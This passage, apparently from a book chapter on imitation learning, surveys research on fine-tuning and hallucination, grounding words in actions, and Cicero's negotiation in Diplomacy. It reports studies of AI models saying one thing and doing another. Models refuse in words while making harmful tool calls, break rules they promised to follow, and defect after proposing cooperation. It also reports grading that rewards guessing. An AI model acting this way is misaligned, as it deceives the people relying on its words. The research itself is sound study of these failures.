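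### Schulman's argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to hallucinate. The Decoder reported that he pictured a pretrained model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it to turn those facts into answers. If the graph already contains the genre of *Star Wars*, a demonstration that gives the genre teaches the model to report facts it has. But if the graph lacks the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, a demonstration that correctly gives the title teaches the model to answer even when it lacks the fact.

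Schulman expected the same problem when small models copy larger ones, because the larger model uses facts in its answers that the smaller one doesn't have. The fall in factual scores after training on ChatGPT conversations, described earlier, fits this prediction but doesn't prove that the missing facts caused it.

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) spelled out the argument in a post. A model trained on an answer it doesn't know can memorise that one answer, which does little harm or good, or it can learn a general lesson, which is to make things up. Goldberg concluded that supervised training cannot teach truthful answering and that reinforcement learning is necessary, because the people who write demonstrations don't know what the model knows. But researchers can find out what a model knows, at least roughly, by asking it, and they soon began testing the argument that way.

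### Known and unknown facts

The first careful tests date from 2024 and used models that are now old. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues asked Google's PaLM 2-S short factual questions, using ten different prompts for each. For every prompt they took the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

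The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When half the dataset was unknown, test accuracy peaked at 43.0%, before the model had learned many of the unknown facts, and fell to 38.8% after 50 passes over the data. When all of it was unknown, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. A simple formula fitted the results closely:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known share) − 8.3 × (unknown share)

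Each share is the number of facts of that type the model had learned so far, divided by the size of the dataset. Either stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the damage.

The model also got worse at answering kinds of question that the training data did not contain. For instance, learning where unfamiliar places are could make it worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge, as Schulman had argued.

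Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested for such a habit more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. A model that can't work out the answers to its unfamiliar training questions can still lower its loss by learning what those answers tend to look like. The researchers called the result a "blind guess" and predicted that the model would fall back on it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

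They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one version of the data, the right answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four options, but the right answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. On new but familiar questions, the model favoured the right answer. As questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards an even split between B and C, whatever the right answer was. This is the average over z from the painter example, measured in a real model. It is good evidence that models copy answering behaviour, but it doesn't show how much of the hallucination in ordinary chat comes from this copying.

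### Bergadena and Milan

Fine-tuning can make models wrong about things they used to know, which copied behaviour does not easily explain. To study this loss on its own, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it did not know. They then tested it on other facts of the same kinds that it had known well before training.

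Accuracy on these held-out facts reached 93% within two passes over the data, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored 11–12 points lower than when trained on known facts alone. Accuracy fell further, from about 64% to 43%, on facts that the small model had known only inconsistently.

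Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations. Fine-tuning might teach the model a habit of answering whether or not it knows the answer, as Schulman argued. New facts might use up the model's limited capacity and push out old ones. Or new facts might interfere with old facts that the model represents similarly.

To separate them, they invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every new fact in both cases. With a million new facts, accuracy on held-out real places fell by 39 points when the invented names resembled real ones, but by at most 4 points when they were random identifiers. A shortage of capacity should have caused similar damage in both cases.

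Two intermediate kinds of name showed a graded effect. The table gives the results for 10,000 new facts. Similarity is the average cosine similarity, measured before fine-tuning, between the model's internal representations of the new names and those of real cities. A value of 1 means that the representations point in the same direction.

| New place names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on held-out facts |
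|---|---|---|
| Pieces of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |
| One piece replaced by random characters | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as a memory that links each place's representation k to a country. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" strengthens the link from k_Bergadena to Greece. It also raises the score of Greece as an answer for Milan, by an amount proportional to

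k_Bergadena · k_Milan

This product is large when the two representations are similar. After enough such changes, Greece can overtake Italy as the model's answer for Milan, and the model forgets where Milan is. A random identifier has a smaller product with Milan, so it does less damage. The account correctly predicts the order of the four kinds of name but not the size of each fall.

The remedy they tested, self-distillation, uses an earlier copy of the model as its teacher. They first train for one pass on known facts, so that the model learns the format, and freeze a copy. Training then continues on known and unknown facts together, with the loss

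loss = log loss on the demonstrations + λ × KL(teacher, model)

The second term penalises the model for moving its token probabilities away from the frozen copy's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, performance on held-out facts fell by about 2 points instead of about 15. The model still learned 93% of the unknown facts, compared with 95% under ordinary fine-tuning. A larger λ protected old facts better but made the model learn new ones more slowly.

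Penalising changes to the parameters themselves worked much less well. The key was to keep the probabilities of likely answers steady. Applying the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, whereas applying it to 76 random tokens made no difference.

Self-distillation also helped on more ordinary training data. After training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, the model's accuracy on held-out factual questions ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points below with self-distillation. These figures are less certain because the test had only 229 questions. Self-distillation did not reduce the quality of the model's answers to instructions.

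### What the forgetting test leaves open

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that this forgetting comes more from interference between similar facts than from copied answering behaviour. Their evidence for this is strong, but it has much less bearing on Schulman's argument as a whole, because they define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. They measured lost knowledge and did not test whether a model admits ignorance of something it never knew. The model in the painter example never knew the birthplace, so its false certainty would not count as a hallucination by their definition.

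The results with random identifiers don't rule out a habit of making things up either. Kaplan and colleagues assume that such a habit would do similar damage whatever the new names looked like. But Kang's models guessed blindly on unfamiliar questions while still answering familiar ones, so a learned habit can be selective too. The model had known the answers to all the held-out questions well, and the habit would be least visible on such questions. Kaplan and colleagues also tested only kinds of question that were in the training data, so it is still unclear why the damage in the 2024 experiments spread to unrelated kinds.

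Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small transformers from scratch on invented biographies. As soon as the models began to learn facts about individuals, they made overconfident predictions about people they had never seen. For these people, an ideal model would have given each birthplace or employer a probability that matched how common it was. The overconfidence appeared before any fine-tuning, so supervised fine-tuning cannot be its only source. Fine-tuning on new people then quickly damaged what the models knew about the old ones.

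Models can also make false claims for reasons other than missing or lost facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. Models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37% of cases, depending on the model and its settings. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

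Grading can also encourage guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on joint work with OpenAI's Adam Kalai and others, Vempala argues that pretraining provably encourages hallucination, and that later training makes it worse by penalising "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

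Reinforcement learning doesn't by itself stop a model from claiming knowledge it lacks. Kang and colleagues gave models 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a blind guess among four options scores −1.75 on average. When declining to answer also scored −3, the models guessed on unfamiliar questions, but when it scored 0, they increasingly declined.

### Demonstrations that say "I don't know"

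The obvious fix is to include demonstrations that admit ignorance. Schulman thought these could teach a model how to express doubt, but that it would need reinforcement learning to learn when to express it. For short factual questions, supervised training can partly teach this too, provided that the demonstrations say "I don't know" only where the particular model being trained doesn't know the answer.

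Kang and colleagues showed why it matters whether demonstrations match what the model knows. They trained one model to say "I don't know" to questions it had found unfamiliar, and another to say it equally often but to questions chosen at random. The first declined more often as new questions became less familiar. The second declined about as often on questions it could answer as on those it couldn't. In the first dataset, the right response depended on whether the model had an answer, which it could partly detect, whereas in the second it was assigned at random.

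Gekhman and colleagues tried the same repair on the dataset in which half the facts were unknown, replacing the answers to those facts with "I don't know". Before the change, the model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. Afterwards, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, and right answers fell from 43% to about 36%. The model became more reliable, but it also declined some questions it would have got right before. Longer training no longer lowered its accuracy on the questions it answered.

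The ability to decline questions a model can't answer seems to carry over to new tasks. *R-Tuning* (2023) divides instruction data by whether the model knows the answer, and trains it to decline the questions it doesn't know. The model could also do this on tasks outside the training data, and training on several tasks at once improved this ability.

Demonstrations that match what one model knows may not match what another knows. Goldberg warned that a student model trained on a teacher model's answers may learn to make up answers when only the teacher knows the facts, and to decline questions that it could have answered but the teacher could not. Demonstrations can also become outdated for a single model, because learning new facts may make it forget old ones that it was trained to give as answers.

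Checking what a model knows also takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million answers to classify their dataset, and they checked only short answers with one correct form. A biography may mix dates the model knows with dates it doesn't, so replacing the whole text with "I don't know" would leave out the dates it knows. For biographies and plot summaries, Kang and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, with a reward model trained not to overrate unfamiliar claims. The resulting texts were more reliably factual than those from supervised fine-tuning or from reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model.

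## Can a model that copies text tie its words to actions in the world?

A model trained only on text can learn a lot about objects and actions, but it can't learn from text what is in front of a particular robot or on a particular screen. Recordings of actions, or practice, can supply much of what is missing. The model may still work out the right action but take a different one.

Three abilities are easy to confuse: using words that refer to real things, knowing which actions are possible in the present situation, and doing what one has said. Having one doesn't guarantee having another. A guidebook refers to real streets but can't show which are closed today, and a driver who has just said that a street is closed may still turn into it.

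### An octopus on the telegraph line

The best-known argument that text alone is not enough to tie words to the world comes from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They distinguish form, such as marks on a page, from meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. Those intentions are usually about something outside language. Bender and Koller claim that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning.

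They illustrate this with a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, which has never seen the islands, listens in until it can predict B's replies very accurately. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a catapult for coconuts and asks B to build one, the octopus gets by with general praise, because B has often replied that way. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, and nothing in B's old messages resembles the answer A needs.

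Bender and Koller accept that data linking words to something outside language could teach meaning, so their argument does not apply in the same way to a model that also learns from captioned pictures or recorded actions.

Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, ask which kinds of experience a learner needs and list five "World Scopes": a curated body of text, the written Internet, perception, acting in a physical setting, and social life. People seldom write down what everyone can see, so perception adds facts that text leaves out. A learner that only watches cannot throw a paper plate and a ceramic one to find out which makes the better frisbee. A learner must also talk to people for a purpose to find out what effect its words have.

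Training on text has taken models further than Bisk and colleagues expected when they wrote of diminishing returns, partly because people have written about so much of the world. But their distinction between watching and acting still matters. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) describes models that also process images as having moved from "reading" to "watching TV".

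### What text can carry

One reply is that words can refer without the speaker having any experience of the thing. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a sentence that falsely credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano, not Gödel. It does so because the history of the name leads back through other speakers to Peano himself. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, their marks would refer to nobody because they would lack this history.

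A language model's training text has the same history as Luke's sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's words may refer too, if the model counts as part of the community that uses them, though they don't claim to have settled whether it does. Their reply doesn't address the question in the octopus story, because the octopus's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts and the octopus would still give A no help with the bear.

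*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects to the story more directly, arguing that an octopus that joins a conversation out of loneliness must already have some idea of what communication is. The paper holds that text is enough to learn how things are related, but that acting in the world also takes motor skills connected to words. On this view, the octopus could understand a good deal about catapults without being able to build one.

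Experiments also suggest that learning to predict sequences can produce an internal model of what they describe. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations, could identify which pieces stood where. When the researchers edited those activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit it. Othello is a favourable case because the list of moves completely determines the position, while ordinary text leaves much of a situation unspecified.

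Relations learned from text also resemble relations learned from pictures. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, compared 33 vision models with 27 language models. In both kinds of model, "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "airplane". They made one table of such similarities from pictures and one from text, then searched, without using captions, for the pairing of rows that made the two tables agree best. Even ten concepts allow 3.6 million pairings. The search found substantially correct pairings for many sets of concepts, but not for arbitrary sets.

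This result weakens a variant of Bender and Koller's argument. They imagined a system that learns from text and photographs with nothing to connect the two, and expected it to be unable to answer questions about a photograph. The structure of text can evidently help to make the connection, but the system still needs photographs in addition to text.

### The sponge that is out of sight

A language model may be able to describe a sponge without having any information about whether one is within reach. SayCan, a Google robot system presented in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), dealt with this by combining a language model with a separate estimate of what the robot could do. The robot had a list of short skills, such as "find a sponge". Each skill had a description in words, a policy for carrying it out, and a value function that estimated from the current camera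 image how likely the skill was to succeed.

Given an instruction, the system works as follows:

1. The language model scores each description on the list by how probable it is as the next step.
2. The value function for each skill estimates its chance of success in the current situation.
3. The system multiplies the two numbers and picks the skill with the highest product.
4. The robot carries out that skill, the system adds its description to the text, and the process repeats until the chosen step is "done".

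In symbols, for an instruction i, a situation s and a skill described by the words ℓ,

P(the skill makes progress) ∝ P(ℓ | i) × P(success | s, ℓ)

The formula assumes that a skill that fails makes no progress.

Suppose someone has spilled a drink and the robot can't see a sponge. The scores might be:

| Skill | Language model's score | Chance of success here | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
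| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.016 |

The most likely sentence describes an action that is almost impossible, so the robot looks for a sponge instead. Once it has found one, its chance of picking the sponge up might rise to 0.9. If the language model then gives that step a score of 0.8, the product is 0.72 and the robot picks up the sponge. The robot could pick up the apple at any point, but that wouldn't help. The fixed list also rules out suggestions a language model might make if it could write freely, such as fetching a vacuum cleaner.

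Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, using Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Human raters judged 84% of its plans correct, and the robot completed 74% of the tasks. Without the value functions, only 67% of the plans were correct. The difference was largest on 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the kitchen, where the full system planned seven correctly, compared with two without the value functions. The language model caused 65% of the full system's errors, for example by stopping after fetching one of two objects.

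The system used cloned policies to carry out skills, which they did more successfully than policies trained by RL. Its value functions came from RL, with people watching videos to judge whether each attempt had worked.

### Practice in a world made of text

SayCan left the language model unchanged. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) instead trained a model through its own actions. They used Flan-T5, with 780 million parameters, in a small grid world described in words. At each step, the model received the goal, the available commands and its three latest observations. A program used the probabilities the model gave to commands such as "turn left" and "pick up" to pick one. The model received a reward for reaching the goal.

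After 250,000 steps, Flan-T5 completed about 80% of a mixture of navigation and object-moving tasks. A version without pretraining stayed below 20% even after 1.5 million steps. Flan-T5 had evidently learned much from text that was useful for acting, although it needed practice to apply what it had learned.

Carta and colleagues also compared RL with cloning on one task, walking to a named object. RL trained on 400,000 steps of practice and cloning on 400,000 recorded steps. Random choices succeeded 30% of the time on this task. In a second test, invented words replaced the names and colours of the objects.

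| Training | Ordinary words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|
| RL | 82% | 74% |
| Cloning a program that always succeeds | 73% | 63% |
| Cloning the RL-trained model | 69% | 70% |

The cloned models' figures have margins of error of seven or eight points, so RL's lead is modest. The failure rate is more striking, since a model cloned from a flawless demonstrator failed a quarter of the time. One possible reason is, again, the lack of recoveries in the demonstrations.

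However, practice tied the model to particular words. When Carta and colleagues replaced the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", success on the mixed tasks fell to 12%. When they translated the walking task into French, it fell to 2%, far worse than random choice. Flan-T5 could translate simple French sentences, but it did not transfer what it had learned about acting to French.

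### Robots and software agents in 2026

Many robots now use vision–language–action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and output movements, so language and perception no longer need to be as separate as they were in SayCan. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes several sources of training for these robots. Text and images provide broad knowledge of objects, while demonstrations on various robots, simulated practice and feedback from real attempts teach physical behaviour. These sources are not interchangeable. For instance, a robot may recognise a new cup without being able to grip it, and its gripper may close without holding anything.

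Demonstrations remain a major source of an agent's movements. McCallum, Parekh and Suglia (2025) write in *FOSSIL* that agents in physical or simulated settings are commonly trained by imitation, usually on the assumption that the demonstrations are close to optimal. Such agents may learn that a task has only one solution, and they cannot judge which of several recorded actions is better. It would be misleading to put a percentage on what demonstrations contribute, because a robot reaching for the right cup uses knowledge learned from pictures and a movement learned from demonstrations at the same time.

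One reason to keep using demonstrations is that real attempts take time and equipment, and a failed one can break something. In McCallum and colleagues' small simulated tasks, an agent trained by RL did hardly better than chance in new situations when it had as much data as the imitators. Carta's model needed less practice partly because it started from a pretrained language model, whereas McCallum's agents learned their policies from scratch.

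A software agent acts by writing text, such as a command or a tool call, so one recording can contain both its words and its actions. Developers often clone recorded agent sessions before RL, as in the Amazon recipe described earlier, though the sessions don't cover every situation. The resulting agents are fairly good at choosing their next step. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested models on 19,663 situations, mostly from simulated households and other text worlds, with some from customer service, web browsing, tool use and coding. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 chose a correct action from the available options in 88% of them. That figure measures the whole system, including whatever RL contributed.

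### Right sum, wrong button

An agent that chooses wrongly may have misread the situation, or it may have read it correctly and still made a bad choice. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, separated the two with a game in which each button pays a random reward with its own average. A good player has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others. A standard method, UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each button a score:

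score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

t is the total number of presses and n is the number of presses of that button. Suppose red has averaged 0.5 over ten presses and blue gave 0.3 on its only press. Red scores 1.19 and blue scores 2.49, so the method tries blue again.

Schmied and colleagues had the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 write out the method, calculate the scores and then choose a button. It identified the highest-scoring button correctly 87% of the time. Even when its calculation was right, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64%). When the researchers made it try every button at the start, it performed nearly as well as UCB, so its main problem was that it rarely tried new buttons.

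The smaller Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, had a different fault. When one button appeared many times in its history, it pressed that button up to 96% of the time, regardless of the reward. Schmied and colleagues compare this to the "copycat" habit of cloned policies and suspect that it comes from training on prediction. Increasing the model's size to 27 billion parameters mostly removed the fault.

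The gap between calculation and choice also appeared in a later test with three buttons. In *PaperGuide* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chose correctly after 41.6% of its correct calculations, and a version trained as a paper-reading agent did so after 50.3%. Random choice would have been correct a third of the time. But Qwen 2.5 calculated correctly in only 13.7% of steps, so its main problem was the calculation.

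Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in much stronger models, although they asked about the facts of each situation separately and did not examine the models' own reasoning. Reading the situation correctly helped GPT-6.1 choose the right action but wasn't sufficient. It chose wrongly in about 10% of the situations where it answered every factual question correctly, and in about 30% of the rest. The situations where it had all the facts right accounted for 85% of its wrong choices, but they made up 94% of all situations, so they would have accounted for 94% of its wrong choices if reading and choosing were unrelated.

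The models needed more than the facts to choose the right action, and what else they needed depended on the task. In artificial situations where the facts determined the action, a short program that combined the models' own factual answers chose correctly at least 96% of the time. In more realistic situations, supplying the correct facts usually improved performance by no more than seven percentage points. For one fast model in a simulated household, stating the next sub-goal added 16 points, while supplying facts added at most five.

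Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, looked inside a model for a gap between its beliefs and its actions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a grid, with a full map in the prompt. Using probes on the model's activations before it began to reason, the researchers could always predict correctly whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They could also predict its position to within one square 95.5% of the time. Since the prompt contained all of this, the probes show only that the model had taken the information in. Yet in three cases the researchers describe, the model walked into a wall after correctly reporting, in a separate query, that the way was blocked.

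Okcu and colleagues then estimated how much value each action lost relative to the best action, given the probes' readings. Reasoning before acting cut this loss by about 43%. The estimate is rough because it relies on preferences inferred from the model's behaviour. Those preferences predicted only 29% of new actions before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions.

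When the researchers inserted written reasoning from another situation, the model's action tended to follow that reasoning. But the model's preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the text, and nearly always before a choice appeared in it. Written reasoning can therefore influence an action without reliably showing when or why the model settled on it.

### Refusing while doing

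A model's words sometimes conflict with its actions in the same response. *Lumen-bench* (2026) collected 16,822 cases in which models responded to harmful requests with a substantive tool call. In 8.6% of them, the model refused or objected in words while making the harmful call, so anyone who checked only the text would have counted the refusals as safe. The rate was 50% for Llama 4 Scout and 1% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no such calls.

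Promises about later behaviour are no more reliable as a check. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) asked agents how firmly they would follow their rules, then pressured them to break those rules. Every agent promised strong or absolute compliance in every run. Gemma then broke the rules in 2.9% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and GLM in 6.2%. These rates are low, but the promises did not help predict which runs would fail.

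A model can also use a word for the wrong action. *From Apology to Action* (2026) had models exchange messages while playing a repeated game in which each could cooperate or defect. In one exchange, Claude proposed that both players cooperate, then defected while its opponent cooperated. In another, it described mutual defection as "cooperation", a word the rules used for the other action. The paper presents these as selected examples, so they don't show how often either mismatch happens.

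### Would recordings of actions be enough?

A language model can't tell whether a sponge is in view because it learned from text alone. A policy cloned from camera pictures and movements can learn that people reach for a sponge only when one is there. Training on recordings of good choices can also correct some bad decisions. Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 on 1.6 million choices from 32,000 games played by the UCB method. The cloned model performed about as well as UCB, whether or not the demonstrations included written calculations. A model can therefore learn to explore by imitation, at least in a game where it can see everything the demonstrator used.

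Judging whether an action will succeed is harder to learn by imitation. Recordings of skilled people contain few failures, and they show what the demonstrator's body or software could do, which may differ from what the model's body or software can do. SayCan needed graded attempts to train its value functions, even though cloning produced its best skills.

Imitation also does little to prevent a model from acting contrary to its own reasoning. If demonstrators always acted on what they wrote, the best-fitting model would too, but training can reach a low average loss with fluent reasoning and poor choices. The log loss is summed over tokens, so in a demonstration with 250 tokens of reasoning and one naming the button, the choice is one term in 251. A model that gives the right button a probability of only 0.21 loses 1.6 nats on that token, or 0.006 nats per token over the whole answer. Giving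 the action token more weight would help, provided that the demonstrations record the action.

A conversation transcript that contains a promise often doesn't record what the speaker did next, and no weighting of the tokens can recover that. Meta's Diplomacy-playing program Cicero had to connect its words to its actions, so it based its messages on the moves it planned.

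## What did imitation leave out when a model had to negotiate in Diplomacy?

Negotiators' messages don't show what they planned to do or which plans they were hiding. When Meta built Cicero to negotiate with people in the board game Diplomacy, it had to add both kinds of information to a model that imitated human messages. Cicero beat most of its human opponents in 2022, though according to a later study, this was due more to its moves than its messages.

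### Private talks, simultaneous moves

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Each turn, they talk privately in pairs, then all submit orders for their armies and fleets at the same time. Taking a defended region usually requires support from a second unit. That unit may belong to another player, so players need allies, but their agreements are not binding.

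*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) explains why Cicero could not learn only by playing against copies of itself. A program trained that way can settle on conventions that people don't share, and one had already done badly among human players in a version of the game without talking.

The researchers therefore took a 2.7-billion-parameter model pretrained on internet text and fine-tuned it on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games on the website webDiplomacy. The model learned to predict each message from the earlier conversation, the board, recent orders and the sender's skill rating on a five-point scale. During play, the researchers always set the rating to five so that the model would imitate the better players.

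Imitation alone produced messages that sounded right but often made no sense. In *AUTOREPLY* (Shi, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), experienced players checked 5,885 messages from games between models trained in a similar way and judged 12% to be nonsense. In one, England offered support it could not give. In another, Russia told Italy that it should have taken Marseilles, which Italy already held. In a third, Austria apologised for a web page that kept sending duplicate messages, although Austria had sent no duplicates. Human players do have trouble with web pages, but the record of their games contains only their complaints about it.

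### Labelling messages with intents

To connect messages to moves, the researchers gave the model an extra input called an intent. A message's intent is the actions that its sender and recipient would most likely take if the conversation ended with that message. For example, if the intent is for Cicero to move into Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the model might ask for that support.

The recorded games did not include intents, and the moves the players made were poor substitutes. Suppose Germany promises to support France and then attacks it. If the researchers had labelled the promise with the attack, the model would have learned to promise support when planning to attack. An honest message could also get the wrong label if a later message changed the sender's plan.

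The researchers instead worked out the intents as follows:

1. They trained a separate model to predict players' orders from the board and the conversation, leaving out turns in which a player had probably lied.
2. For each message in the data, they cut off the conversation just after it and added a line from each player saying "I've entered those orders", as if the two had agreed.
3. They used the orders that the model then predicted as the message's intent.
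4. They trained the dialogue model to predict the message with this intent as an input.

The team used the dialogue model to find the lies in step 1. They scored each turn by the probability the model gave to a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" at the start of the next turn, then removed the 5% of turns that scored highest. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) reports how much each refinement helped on 194 hand-labelled messages. The simplest version predicted the right orders for 77% of them. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy dialogue raised this to 87%, adding the lines of agreement raised it to 93%, and removing probable lies raised it to 97%.

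The dialogue model still trained on the lies, but each lie now had a label that matched what it proposed. During play, a planning program supplied the intent, so a truthful intent would usually produce a truthful message.

### Better messages, nearly the same loss

Two expert players rated messages from three versions of the model in 126 game situations and judged whether each message was notably better than an average player's. The last column gives perplexity, which falls as log loss falls, so lower values mean the model predicted human messages better.

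| Input to the model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% | 8.02 |
| Conversation and game state | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% | 7.94 |
| Conversation, game state and intents | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% | 7.70 |

The share of high-quality messages nearly doubled, while the log loss fell only from 2.08 to 2.04 nats per token, or about 2%. The loss probably changed so little because the plan, like the choice of button in the earlier example, may affect only one or two tokens, such as the name of a province. Someone choosing between these models by imitation score would have had little reason to prefer the third.

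The ratings are weakened by the fact that both experts belonged to the research team and had picked situations they found interesting, although they did not know which model had written each message. The intents made little difference to consistency with the board, improving it by only four messages out of 126. They mainly improved consistency with the plan and overall quality.

### Telling the victim

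Cicero based its messages on the move it intended to make that turn. This helped it coordinate with allies, but it could also reveal an attack to its target. Human players seldom announce an attack to the victim, so the training data contained few examples of such messages. Bakhtin and colleagues found that hostile intents sometimes put the model in situations that its training data didn't cover.

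To limit these leaks, they added a filter based on the likely effect of each message:

1. The dialogue model wrote eight candidate messages.
2. For each candidate, the planning program predicted how the recipient would play after reading it.
3. The program then estimated Cicero's final score if it carried out its planned move against that play.
4. If the estimates differed enough, the filter discarded the three worst candidates, and Cicero sent one of the others at random.

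"Enough" meant a gap of at least 0.007 points or a ratio of at least 1.1. A whole game is worth 1 point, and the average player scores 0.143. The team set these limits so that the filter would act in about 15% of cases. In a test on 127 situations, when experts preferred one of two messages, they chose the one the filter had accepted 62% of the time, a modest improvement over the 50% expected by chance. The filter also had no rule about who was allowed to know what, so it could hold back a secret only if revealing it would lower Cicero's own expected score.

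Cicero also filtered messages with a set of 16 classifiers trained to tell human messages from corrupted ones. The set rejected about half of the messages the model wrote during the league games. Another filter caught 65% of messages that contradicted Cicero's plan, but also discarded 24% of those that didn't.

### "Thanks for agreeing"

Cicero also had to predict what the other players would do. The obvious method was to clone human players' moves, using the conversation as part of the input, but a false message could easily mislead such a model. In one position, a cloned model gave a 94% probability to England moving an army to Norway. The researchers then added a message from Russia: "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had made no such agreement, but the model now gave an 85% probability to a move to Belgium.

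In human games, players usually send such thanks only after a real agreement. The cloned model had learned that the thanks and the move go together, but not that the agreement causes both. This is the same kind of causal confusion as in the brake light example.

Cicero's remedy was an algorithm called piKL. It assumes that each player wants a high score but also tends to play as people usually do. For player i, it looks for the policy πᵢ that maximises

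uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ KL(πᵢ, τᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the player's expected score, π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' policies, and τᵢ is the cloned policy, which takes the conversation into account. λ sets how much it costs to depart from τᵢ. If the other players' policies are fixed, the best choice gives each action a the probability

πᵢ(a) ∝ τᵢ(a) exp(Qᵢ(a)/λ)

where Qᵢ(a) is the expected score from that action. The algorithm repeats this calculation for all the players it is considering, because each one's best choice depends on the others'.

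Suppose the cloned policy gives Belgium 85% and Norway 15%, but Norway is worth 0.05 points more to England. The probability of Norway rises only to 17% with λ = 0.3, but to 96% with λ = 0.01. Cicero used a range of λ values when predicting other players, since some stick more closely than others to what the conversation suggests.

The expected scores came from reinforcement learning, in which Cicero played against itself while a similar penalty kept it close to human play. To predict a player's move, Cicero used only its conversation with that player. This kept it from predicting an opponent's move as if the opponent knew about plans Cicero had made with an ally.

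### Forty league games

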